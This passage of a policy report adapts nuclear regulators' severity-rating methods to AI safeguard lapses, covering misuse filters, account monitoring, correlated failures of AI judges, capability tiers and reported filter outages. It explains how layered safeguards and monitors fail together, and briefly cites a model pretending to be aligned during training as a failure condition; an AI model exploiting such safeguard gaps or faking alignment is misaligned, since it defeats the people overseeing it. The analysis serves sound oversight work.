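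An AI auditor could borrow that approach by assuming that a serious attacker has reached the unfiltered route. The auditor would not need to know how many attempts there were or what share used that route. But a gap on a route with no customers would get the same rating as a gap on the developer's main app.

The NRC's *Public Radiation Safety Significance Determination Process* sets numerical limits for radiation. A routine release is white if a member of the public could have received more than the plant's design objectives allow, yellow above 0.1 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and red above 0.5 rem. Wrongly packaged shipments are rated by their contents, even if they arrived without incident. A shipment that should have gone in the stronger "Type B" package is white, yellow if its contents exceed five times the limit for the weaker type, and red if they exceed ten times.

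#### Security

Security rules are more relevant to AI because the threat is a person looking for a weak point. Staff once relied on qualitative considerations and management discretion to rate cases in which a plant left sensitive security documents unsecured. That approach "did not produce consistent or repeatable outcomes", according to the NRC's *Technical Basis for the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process* (2026). The agency replaced it with a decision tree, which appears in the NRC's *Baseline Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026). For paper documents and unencrypted files on portable devices, setting aside those in transit, the thresholds are:

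| Where the plant left the material | Easy to notice, such as on a desk | Hard to notice, such as in a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the plant's protected area | always green | always green |
| Elsewhere on site, locked, with known staff and entry records | white after 14 days | white after 30 days |
| Elsewhere on site without those controls, or off site with them | white after 1 hour | white after 96 hours |
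| Off site without those controls | white at once | white at once |

The tree applies only to information that would help an attacker. Its rating does not depend on whether anyone read the material, because that is partly outside the company's control. Like the SDP for reactor safety, the tree rates the condition the company created. The NRC would handle an actual leak under its enforcement policy.

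For most other weaknesses in physical protection, inspectors use one table to rate how easily an adversary could find and exploit the weakness, from I to III, and another to rate the damage to the plant's defences. If several exploitability criteria apply, the inspector averages them. Inspectors then look up the colour where the two results meet, without having to estimate how often attacks occur. The NRC reasons that a fault in a procedure is usually easier to exploit than a guard's one-off mistake, because the fault is predictable and anyone who watches the site for long enough may notice it.

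The missing check that left the filter off is also a fault in a procedure, but outsiders could find it much sooner than they would find one at a nuclear plant. They can send the AI service a borderline request and see whether it answers, perhaps with little effort, whereas studying a plant requires watching it without being noticed.

The NRC also distinguishes between weaknesses in a test and lapses in operation. A company that spots and corrects a mistake by its own staff in an emergency drill gets no finding, since a penalty would discourage it from looking. The NRC has been stricter about security exercises. When a mock attack force defeated a plant's defences, the company received a green finding, according to the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). In that February paper, staff proposed to stop issuing those findings, arguing that simulations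 and time-outs can distort the results and that the labels "effective" and "ineffective" had led to a win-or-lose mindset. They acknowledged that the change could look like less accountability. AI developers hire people to attack their filters, and an auditor who rated every successful attack as a finding would give developers a reason to hire less aggressive testers.

#### Cyber security

The NRC's *Cybersecurity Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026) was restricted until this May. It has four steps, in which inspectors ask whether an attacker has a path to an important digital device, whether the device has a weakness to exploit, whether the plant would detect and respond to the attack, and whether the plant could limit the effects in time. If the plant passes any step, the finding is generally of very low significance.

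If it fails them all, the rating depends on how many important safety systems the attack would disable. The significance is low (white) for one, moderate (yellow) for two, and high (red) for three or more. The inspector gives no credit for a different system that could do the same job. The basic method leaves out the likelihood of an attack and how long the weakness existed. If the result seems unrepresentative, staff may estimate the change in core damage frequency, including exposure time, but they must explain any difference between the two ratings.

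These questions give an awkward result when applied to the filter. The open route is a path, the missing filter is the weakness, and account monitoring may spot a person only after the model has answered. An inspector could conclude that the developer would have been too late and give the finding the severity of the weapon itself, presumably red. Refusals would still have stopped nine in ten attempts in the invented case, but a yes-or-no question about whether a layer prevents harm can't capture partial protection.

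### The filter failure under the seven attributes

An auditor who applied Appendix M to the filter would start by trying to exclude colours, and could exclude at most one. The auditor could exclude red by trusting the invented inputs, but not after allowing for errors in them. Green can't be excluded either, because attempts may simply have followed ordinary traffic. When numbers are lacking, the NRC lets its staff draw analogies with the ratings in its other appendices, but no such collection of ratings exists for AI.

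The attributes give the auditor more to work with:

| Attribute | Facts about the filter failure | Use for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defence in depth | Refusals and account monitoring still worked | Carries over |
| Safety margin | No standard says how well the filter must work | Needs a new reference point |
| Extent of condition | One route, but the release procedure may cover others | Carries over |
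| Degree of degradation | Filter completely off on that route | Carries over |
| Exposure time | 30 days | Carries over for filters, but not for stolen weights |
| Recovery actions | Filter restored, but answers already given | Needs a new meaning |
| Additional attributes | How easily strangers could find and use the gap | Has to cover the attacker's behaviour |

Defence in depth carries over best, provided the auditor checks how the layers depend on each other. Suppose the developer's monitoring staff found suspicious accounts through the filter's alerts. With the filter off, they would have had no alerts to lead them to those accounts. If monitoring then failed every time, the added risk in the case where all attackers moved would be about 8 × 10⁻⁵, five times the figure with monitoring working and close to the red threshold. An auditor who only counted "two of three layers intact" would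 miss this.

To assess extent of condition, the auditor should check whether engineers used the same faulty release procedure on other routes and whether the filter stayed on there. The NRC tells analysts not to assume failures beyond the condition they found, so an auditor who finds the filters working on the other routes should not rate the finding as though those filters had failed.

Safety margin is harder to assess for the filter. A pump has a required flow, and an engineer can measure how far the pump exceeds it. The filter's nearest equivalent to a required flow is the performance the developer claimed, so a developer that claimed little would appear to have plenty of margin.

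Recovery also works differently, because restarting a failed pump restores cooling to the core, while switching the filter back on does not retrieve the answers people already have. The developer could still use its stored traffic to identify a person who got dangerous instructions and contact the police, perhaps weeks before any weapon existed. The NRC's 2016 draft would have refused credit for recovery plans that a plant improvised after the fact, and it makes sense to give the developer credit only if it had its procedure ready beforehand.

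The first six attributes leave out attackers. Whether attackers moved to the open route could decide the finding's colour, but the auditor can record that only under "additional attributes". The omission is understandable because the NRC wrote Appendix M mainly for equipment and covers adversaries in its security rules. An AI version should make exploitability a separate attribute.

A panel could defend white because two layers remained and the exposure lasted a single month. Another panel could defend yellow because the filter was entirely off, the cause was a procedure rather than a slip, and no one can retrieve the answers. Sign-up conditions seem the best way to choose between them. White is the stronger answer if new customers needed a contract and an identity check, and yellow is stronger if anyone with an email address could join in minutes. But Appendix M has no rule that makes sign-up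 conditions decisive, and a panel that gave more weight to the remaining layers would be following it just as faithfully.

### Turning judgements into rules

That freedom is the method's main weakness. Appendix M is quick and produces a record that a developer could answer point by point, but it does not show that two panels would give the same finding the same colour. The NRC's experience with unsecured documents suggests that they often might not.

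The NRC has sometimes used qualitative judgement as a stopgap while it works out a rule. Its public radiation appendix once had no way to rate wrongly packaged radioactive shipments, because nobody had anticipated them. Staff rated one such finding with Appendix M while they wrote a new part of the radiation appendix to cover the whole category. They also used Appendix M for some findings about FLEX, the portable backup equipment that plants keep for extreme events. At the time, analysts knew too little about how reliable the equipment was and how well people would operate it outside the control room. The NRC says analysts have since largely filled that gap in their knowledge.

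An AI regulator could do the same, using a qualitative method for its first few filter failures and then writing thresholds for later ones. If it borrowed the NRC's thresholds for security documents, a filter failure on a route open to anyone would be white at once, because such a route resembles a place open to the public. A route for vetted customers resembles a locked area with entry records, so a hard-to-notice gap there would still be green after 30 days and turn white on the 31st. Any two auditors would agree on that rating, but no evidence about weapon-seekers shows that day 31 is more dangerous than day 30. The decision tree also can't rate a finding above white, however dangerous the model behind the filter is.

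Thresholds like these are policy choices, and NRC staff now have more freedom to make them. In October 2025 they asked the agency's commissioners to approve a revised security method to "reduce subjectivity, add risk insights, and promote consistency" (*Recommended Revisions to the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process*, 2025). They withdrew the request in June 2026 because such changes no longer need the Commission's approval (*Staff Requirements Memorandum SECY-25-0087*, 2026). The revised rules took effect on 9 July. A few cases still go to Appendix M, where a panel of managers has to weigh the attributes. These include rare, substantial failures to defend a plant against the attack it must be able to withstand.

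## Rating by the number of safeguards left intact

In the first years of the SDP, an NRC inspector could give a finding a colour rating without running a risk model, by adding up points for the safety systems that still worked. The NRC's *Significance Determination of Reactor Inspection Findings for At-Power Situations* (2000) describes the method. An AI auditor who counts the remaining safeguards would be doing something similar, but the NRC already knew roughly how often each kind of system failed.

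### The early worksheets

The inspector took one path to core damage at a time and gave it a letter from A to H for how likely it was to start while the fault lasted. An A meant an event that happens about once every one to ten years, such as a loss of main feedwater, and a fault that lasted more than 30 days. Each tenfold drop in the event's frequency moved the letter one step toward H. A fault of 3 to 30 days also moved it one step, and a shorter fault moved it two. If nobody knew when the fault began, the inspector assumed it had lasted half the time since the equipment was last known to work.

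The inspector then gave credits for whatever could still stop the accident:

| What remained | Credits | Assumed chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting the failed equipment | 1 | 1 in 10 |
| One train driven by a steam turbine | 1 | 1 in 10 |
| One train of another kind | 2 | 1 in 100 |
| One system of two or more similar trains | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two trains with no shared cause of failure | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |

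Actions by the plant's operators earned 1 to 4 credits, depending on how often people get them wrong. The letter and the total gave the colour. This table shows how many credits led to each one, on a scale that stopped at 6:

| Letter | Credits for green | For white | For yellow | For red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 or fewer |
| B | 5 or more | 4 | 3 | 2 or fewer |
| C | 4 or more | 3 | 2 | 1 or none |
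| D | 3 or more | 2 | 1 | none |
| E | 2 or more | 1 | none | not possible |
| F | 1 or more | none | not possible | not possible |
| G, H | any number | not possible | not possible | not possible |

Each credit stands for a factor of ten, so adding credits multiplies probabilities. Row A covers events that happen between once a year and once in ten years. With 5 credits, the safeguards all fail together in 1 of 100,000 such events, which gives a frequency between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ per year, the white band. The worksheet was a small risk model with every number rounded to a power of ten.

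For the plant with the broken backup pump, lost feedwater and a 60-day fault lead to row A of the worksheet. The other pump is one train, worth 2 credits, and feed and bleed is worth another 2 because operators fail at it one time in a hundred. Four credits in row A is yellow, whereas the full calculation gave white. The worksheet put 60 days in the same column as a whole year, for which the full calculation also gives yellow. A risk analyst had to confirm any colour above green, so the licensee would not have had to accept the rounded result.

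The NRC also restricted what could earn credit. Equipment counted only if the licensee tracked it under the agency's Maintenance Rule, which gave some assurance that it met reliability goals. Restarting failed equipment counted only if operators had the time, access, training, written procedures and tools to do it. When a function needed several things to work together, such as a pump and an operator, the function got the credit of the least reliable one. A system of similar trains got 3 credits whether it had two trains or five, because a single cause could disable them all.

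The agency later gave up the worksheets because they went out of date. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for the At-Power Significance Determination Process* (2020), they became less accurate as plants modified their equipment and revised their own risk models. Instead of rewriting the notebooks for every site, the agency moved to its SPAR computer models, which represent individual components and not just whole trains. It was archiving the notebooks by the time of *The Significance Determination Process (SDP) for Findings At-Power* (2012). A worksheet for AI would go out of date faster, because a developer may replace its model several times a year.

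### A list of layers for AI

An AI count needs a list of layers and a test for whether each one is intact. The list could look like this:

| Layer | When an auditor could count it |
|---|---|
| Trained refusals | People trying to beat the refusals have measured how often they fail, on the version in use |
| Input and output filters | The filters were on for the affected route, and testers have measured them in the same way |
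| Access limits | Staff really did vet the customers on that route |
| Account monitoring and response | Alerts reached someone who could act before the user had what they wanted |
| Security of the weights | Only for findings about theft of the model |

Monitoring and response share a row because neither stops anyone without the other. Ziosi and colleagues describe monitoring as mainly a way to detect and escalate, which reduces risk only if its signals reliably trigger an intervention. Under the NRC's rule for functions that need several parts, the pair would get only as much credit as the weaker one.

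Weight security protects against theft of the model, which is a different path to harm from misuse through an app. Even good security does nothing to stop someone who types harmful requests into the app, and the other safeguards do little once a thief has a copy of the weights. The NRC avoided mixing safeguards from different paths by listing the relevant systems separately for each accident path, and an AI auditor should do the same.

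Giving any of these layers more than one credit would be hard to justify, and some might not earn even that. Ziosi and colleagues say the methods for steering a model while it runs are brittle, citing a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. They also warn that monitoring can get worse as users and models change, so a credit should expire unless the developer repeats the tests.

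If every layer earns one credit, the total is the number of layers left. An auditor could then use row D of the NRC's table as the whole scale: green for three or more layers, white for two, yellow for one and red for none. This scale still makes an assumption about attackers, because row D corresponds to a particular event frequency. For a fault lasting 3 to 30 days, that frequency is once in 100 to 1,000 years.

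### When one cause defeats several layers

Adding credits is only valid if the layers fail independently. Suppose three layers each fail 1 time in 10. If they are independent, all three fail together 1 time in 1,000. Now suppose that a fifth of each layer's failures come from a single cause that defeats all three at once:

0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 1 time in 50

The layers can also all fail for separate reasons, which adds about 0.0005. The total is about 0.0205, twenty times the figure for independent layers, so the three layers are worth about 1.7 credits rather than 3. Reliability engineers call the one-fifth in this calculation the beta factor.

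A fourth layer with the same shared cause would only lower the total failure probability from 0.0205 to 0.0200. A layer that fails half the time, but for unrelated reasons, would lower it to about 0.0103. An auditor who counts layers would rate the two additions equally, or might prefer the first because it performs better when tested alone.

There is little evidence about how far real AI safeguards share causes of failure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured shared failures for one kind of safeguard, the checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action such as deleting a database. One layer was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were AI models acting as judges. The test set had 1,119 actions, of which 560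 were dangerous enough that they should be blocked.

Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of those 560 actions. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time. In the NRC's units, each judge alone was worth about one credit, and the pair about 1.3. Pairing a judge with the rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, but the rules and one of the same judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

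Using judges from different companies barely helped. Yang paired a judge from a third vendor with each of the others, and each pair was still worth only about 1.3 to 1.4 layers. A layer's accuracy on its own was also a poor guide to how much it added. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing the judges missed.

These results probably overstate how well the safeguards work, because nobody in the experiment was trying to get past them. Yang warns that even two layers that look independent on these tests may not withstand an attacker who looks for cases both will miss. The rules also missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a subject area they were not written for, so a safeguard's independence from the judges helps only if it is also reasonably good at catching dangerous actions.

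In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) looked for shared failures among seven alignment techniques, which are methods for making a model itself behave as its developers intend. They compared the techniques against seven conditions that could make one fail, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that pretends to be aligned during training. The three techniques that fit most easily into current training use feedback from people, feedback from other AI systems, or supervision by a weaker system. By their assessment, all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. Debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and representation engineering, which adjusts a model's internal activity, had more complementary weaknesses.

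Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it gives no failure rates, but it is still a good reason for an auditor to count all of a developer's safety training as one layer, however many techniques it includes.

Software engineers ran into the same problem earlier. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson found that independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. It also cites research in which the errors of different AI models became more alike as the models became more capable. If that holds for safeguards, a count that was about right for one generation of models would overstate the protection around the next.

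Shared causes also affect how much risk a lapse adds. With three independent layers, losing one raises the chance that an attempt gets through from 0.001 to 0.01, an increase of 0.009. With the shared cause, the chance rises from 0.0205 to about 0.0265, an increase of about 0.006. The second developer has much less protection left, but its lapse added less risk. The NRC's ΔCDF measures this added risk, while a count of remaining layers measures the protection left.

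The worksheets blurred this difference too, because they had no step for subtracting the baseline. Even with both backup pumps working, the miniature plant would get 5 credits in row A, which is white. The missing step did not matter much for the broken pump, because the failure made core damage by that path thirty times as frequent. But if AI layers mostly fail together, an auditor could rate the developer's normal state and attribute that rating to the lapse.

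### The filter failure by count

With the filter off, refusals and account monitoring remain, so a simple count of the remaining safeguards gives a white rating. If the monitoring staff relied on the filter's alerts, only refusals remain and the finding is yellow. If the staff did not rely on those alerts, and the developer also vetted every customer on that route, three safeguards remain and the finding is green.

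The full worksheet accounts for how often attempts occur. If all ten serious attempts a year use the open route, and 1 in 1,000 would lead to mass harm with no safeguards to stop it, such an attempt occurs once in 100 years. This frequency falls exactly on the boundary between two rows of the NRC's frequency table, so for a 30-day fault the letter is C or D. Refusals fail 1 time in 10 and monitoring fails 1 time in 5, so each rounds to one credit. With two credits, the finding is yellow in row C and white in row D.

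One more day without the filter would move the letter up to B or C and the colour to red or yellow, although the added risk would grow by only about 3%. If attempts followed ordinary traffic instead, the event would occur once in 2,000 years, the letter would be E and the finding would be green. These results broadly match the direct calculation, which gave yellow if all the attackers moved and green if none did.

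When a deficiency made the initiating event more likely, the worksheets let the inspector raise the event's frequency, but only by factors of ten and "on the basis of judgement alone". An AI auditor could use the same step to account for attackers who look for a gap, moving the finding from row E towards row C or D. The auditor would have to write down the reason.

### Easy to check and easy to inflate

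The plain count is attractive because most of the information it requires is already recorded. The auditor needs to know whether each layer was on, on which routes and for how long, but doesn't need to know how many people want a biological weapon. If a developer argues that monitoring worked on the affected route, the auditor can often settle the question by checking the logs. The NRC meant field inspectors and their supervisors to do most of the worksheet ratings themselves, and an AI auditor with a small staff would benefit from a similarly simple method.

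However, two auditors will only get the same count if they start from the same list of safeguards. If one treats input and output filters as two layers and the other treats them as one, their ratings could differ by a colour. The sensible rule is to count the filters as one layer when they run on the same underlying model.

A bigger problem is that layers differ in strength. In the example, losing the filter adds 4.75 times as much risk as losing account monitoring, but either loss leaves two layers intact, so counting layers gives both a white rating.

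Developers would also have a reason to add weak layers. Suppose the developer in the example installs a second filter, built on a similar AI model, that stays on while the first is off. Three layers then remain, and the rating for the same lapse drops from white to green. If Yang's results carry over to misuse filters, the second filter is worth perhaps a third of a layer. A developer that spent the same money on greatly improving one filter would get no benefit in the rating.

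The NRC's cap on credit for similar trains is a partial answer. An auditor could likewise give one credit in total to all the filters that use AI models to read requests, unless the developer shows that they catch different things. To show that, the developer would have to run the same hard requests through every layer and count how many get past all of them, first with the failed layer on and then with it off. Those results would be better evidence than the number of safeguards left intact.

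Even with an accurate count, the auditor wouldn't know what the model could do for someone who got past every layer. A model that can barely help with biology would get the same white rating as one that could guide a novice through the work, if each had two layers left.

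## Rating by how capable the affected model is

The NRC rates a wrongly packaged radioactive shipment by its contents, and an AI auditor could treat the model behind a broken filter in the same way. The same lapse matters more on a model that could help someone cause mass harm, so the model's capability tier could stand in for the consequences that a plant's risk model would calculate. A capability tier is the level that a developer or regulator assigns to a model for the harm it could enable. (The international scale for nuclear events has a related feature, a cap on ratings based on the worst harm the material could do.)

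In the example finding, the capability tier would replace the invented 1 in 1,000 chance that an attempt leads to mass harm once it is past every layer. Developers already publish tiers and use them to decide which safeguards a model needs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made what it calls an if-then commitment to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model exceeds a certain level of capability.

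### The tiers in use at the end of 2026

Sixteen AI developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published their own frameworks, as Jackson and colleagues recount.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model is High if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented ones. The Decoder reports that High models need safeguards before release, while Critical models need them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and OpenAI's management decides. The 2025 framework does not describe the capability tests in detail, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

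OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows how it assigns a level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, based on a few days of internal evaluations and expert opinion. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it made Astra its first Critical model because it had concluded that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Between the two announcements, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework.

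Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2. A model passes CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It passes CB-2 if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon with effects that could match or exceed those of COVID-19. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decisions on its risk assessments.

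Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets Critical Capability Levels for each kind of harm, and the company tests its own models against them. The EU's AI Act has one tier and presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice set finer tiers themselves. For each systemic risk, they must define measurable tiers based mainly on capability, including at least one that their model has not reached, or explain why other criteria suit the risk better.

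### A matrix of tier and degradation

A rating matrix has the model's tier on one side and the state of its safeguards on the other. To fill one in, suppose that each step up in tier makes an attempt ten times as likely to succeed once it is past the safeguards: 1 in 10,000 for a model below CB-1, 1 in 1,000 for a model past CB-1, and 1 in 100 for a model past CB-2. Suppose also that a fifth of all attempts arrive by the affected route, which is between the 5% and 100% in the earlier calculations. With the other invented numbers unchanged, a 30-day lapse gives these results:

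| Model's tier | Filter weakened (misses 1 attempt in 5, not 1 in 20) | Filter off, other layers working | Every layer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below CB-1 | green (5 × 10⁻⁸) | green (3 × 10⁻⁷) | yellow (1.6 × 10⁻⁵) |
| Past CB-1 | green (5 × 10⁻⁷) | white (3 × 10⁻⁶) | red (1.6 × 10⁻⁴) |
| Past CB-2 | white (5 × 10⁻⁶) | yellow (3 × 10⁻⁵) | red (1.6 × 10⁻³) |

An auditor would only need to look up the colour. The example finding is white if the model is past CB-1 and yellow if it is past CB-2.

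The row for models below CB-1 would seldom matter for filters, because a missing filter on a weak model is not a deficiency to rate if the developer never promised one. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for example, described separate sets of safeguards for two groups of models and listed real-time filters under the stricter set.

The tenfold step between tiers is my assumption, and no developer has published a figure for it. If passing CB-2 made success only three times as likely, the example finding would come to about 9 × 10⁻⁶ and stay white. The step could be small because well-funded weapons teams are presumably much rarer than amateurs and would make fewer attempts. It could also be far larger than ten if the rating accounted for how many people a new weapon could kill.

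#### A real lapse in the matrix

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a case much like the invented one. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate the answers. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access, often with checks that would not have stopped even the amateurs CB-1 is about. The setting that switched off the filters had also switched off the logging, so reviewers saw none of that traffic.

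The matrix has no column for this lapse, because the lapse disabled two layers while the model's own refusals presumably still worked. The matrix also leaves out duration. With the example's numbers, losing both the filter and account monitoring would be rated yellow if it lasted 30 days and red if it lasted eleven months.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. It had a Claude model read every message people sent in that period, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of those, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is reassuring, but the example's numbers imply only about two serious attempts on such a route in eleven months, and a 16% chance of none. Anthropic also says the discovery makes it more likely that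 there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

### Weaknesses of the tier as a measure

The developer under review sets the tier and can change what it means. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discloses the change. Anthropic accepts that its models may significantly help such people but says they do not meet the new threshold. If the example finding concerned a model like that, the change in wording alone would move it from yellow to white.

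Outsiders can only partly check these decisions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February assessment of the risk from automated AI research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the assessment relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not made public, including its internal tests. Still, developers don't always choose the milder tier. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on its own initiative, a level that requires it to add stronger safeguards.

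Developers also disagree about which harms need a tier. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, so a failed cyber safeguard on equally capable models could be a lapse on a Critical model at OpenAI and have no tier at Anthropic. OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework, while Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation in 2025. A regulator would have to write its own tiers, or a conversion table, before comparing findings across companies.

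OpenAI also wants common thresholds. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the company complains that it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. It proposes to base shared thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). InfoCom adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, which come from the company's internal code. Perplexity is also a poor basis for a rating because it measures general ability, while an auditor needs to know how much a model helps with a particular harm.

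One company can rate the same model differently for different harms, so an auditor has to pick the tier for the harm that the failed safeguard was meant to prevent. If a model is rated Critical for hacking and lower for biology, a broken biology filter should get the biology tier. Stolen weights should get the model's highest tier, because a thief can use every ability the model has.

There are also few tiers, so models of very different ability share a row. Anthropic says that older models such as Claude Opus 4 fell well below the level needed to help with dangerous biological research, but that it can't give the same assurance about current ones, according to myportal.gr's *Η Anthropic απέτρεψε απόπειρα χρήσης της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026). Since Anthropic also says no current model meets the reworded CB-2, old and new models would get the same rating for the same lapse. The Next Web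 describes a second lapse in which contractors got unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and the model ran without biological filters for about two weeks. The matrix would rate those two weeks no higher than two weeks without filters on a model from a year earlier.

A tier also leaves out how many people use the model. A model that helps attackers a tenth as much as another, but receives ten times as many attempts, adds the same risk. In a September threat report, Anthropic (2026) listed notable misuse it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance and cyber operations. The misuse involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but not its most powerful classes, Fable and Mythos, except in one case of someone covertly copying a model's abilities. An auditor who looked only at failures on the most capable models would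 therefore miss much of the harm that people attempt. The report does not show that weaker models are more dangerous, since they have been on sale for longer and Anthropic could only report misuse it had caught.

### How well tests predict harm

A matrix based on tiers is only as reliable as the tests used to assign models to them. The best direct evidence on biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial published in February 2026. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory work of the kind needed to make a virus from genetic material. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

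Those percentages represent 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. With so few successes, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The participants were also ordinary novices, whereas an auditor worries most about unusually capable or persistent attackers.

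The result still casts doubt on the matrix's rating. Anthropic had put biological filters on some of its models by May 2025, so an auditor would probably have placed a model of that generation in the CB-1 row (developers sometimes assign a tier as a precaution) and rated the example finding white. The trial suggests that the model might have been little help to a novice in a laboratory, in which case green would have been fairer. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and Anthropic's change of view about its newer models is a reason not to apply the result to a lapse in late 2026.

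Tests can also fail at the top of the capability range. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's clearest evaluations have saturated, meaning they no longer register gains in capability. A saturated test can show that a model has passed a low threshold, but not how close it is to the next one. The developer therefore has to rely on judgement to decide whether the model has reached the next threshold, which is the decision that matters most to the rating.

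Real misuse may not resemble capability tests. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* (2026) describes a request for help with a grant application, which Anthropic blocked. The proposed research aimed to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The work could have led to better vaccines, but Anthropic was suspicious partly because it would take place at a military research institute. A test of laboratory knowledge would be a poor measure of how much a well-written grant application helps such a project.

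### Fixing the tier before the finding

The main argument for using tiers is that developers set and publish them before anyone finds a lapse. An auditor who wants to be lenient cannot lower the tier, and a developer that has publicly rated its model High would struggle to argue afterwards that an unguarded route was harmless. The auditor is left to judge mostly how badly the safeguards failed, which logs and tests can often settle.

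That argument holds only if the auditor knows which version of a tier applied. Anthropic's policy went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Anthropic's board approves each change, and the company publishes the new version with a log of the differences by the day it takes effect, so an auditor can look up the wording in force on any date.

A model's tier can also change during a lapse. If one of Astra's safeguards had failed on 7 August for 30 days, the lapse would have begun when OpenAI could not rule out that the model was Critical and ended after the company had confirmed that it was. Using the later tier is closer to the NRC's approach of rating the actual condition, since the model was presumably about as capable in August as in September and only OpenAI's knowledge had changed. But the developer would then get a harsher rating because it had tested its model more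 thoroughly, so an auditor who wants developers to keep testing has a reason to use the earlier tier.

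## The nuclear event scale and severity scales for AI incidents

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) grades nuclear events from 0 to 7. When an event has harmed nobody, officials first limit its rating based on the worst accident that kind of facility could have, which is something like assigning a capability tier. They then choose a rating within that limit by counting the safety layers that were left. They can do this without a risk model of the facility.

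Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency developed the nuclear event scale in 1990. Nuclear accidents in the 1980s had drawn worldwide press attention, and the experts wanted a scale like those for earthquakes, so that every country would describe an event in the same terms. The IAEA's *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) gives the rules for using it.

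### Levels, grounds and raters

The designers meant each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below it.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | One death from radiation |
| 3 | Serious incident | A running reactor with no emergency power of its own |
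| 2 | Incident | A faulty door lock, one more failure away from a worker's dangerous exposure |
| 1 | Anomaly | Contamination above the authorised limit for an area |
| 0 | Below scale | One failed part in a backup system, found in a routine test |

Officials rate an event on up to three grounds and keep the highest rating. The first is harm to people and the environment. For accidents at Levels 4 to 7, they look at how much radioactive material escaped rather than the doses people received, because a quick evacuation can keep doses low even after a severe accident. The second ground is damage to barriers and controls on the site, such as a core that melts inside an intact containment building. The third is defence in depth, which covers events in which safety measures failed without consequences. The IAEA included this ground because most events cause no harm and would otherwise be rated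 0. An event rated only on defence in depth can't go above Level 3.

Each country rates its own events. Almost 80 states have appointed INES National Officers, according to the European Nuclear Society, and these officers post ratings on a network that the IAEA runs. Posting is voluntary, but the IAEA encourages countries to report events at Level 2 or above, and any others that attract international interest, within 24 hours if possible. If the facts are still unclear, officials can give a provisional level and explain any later change.

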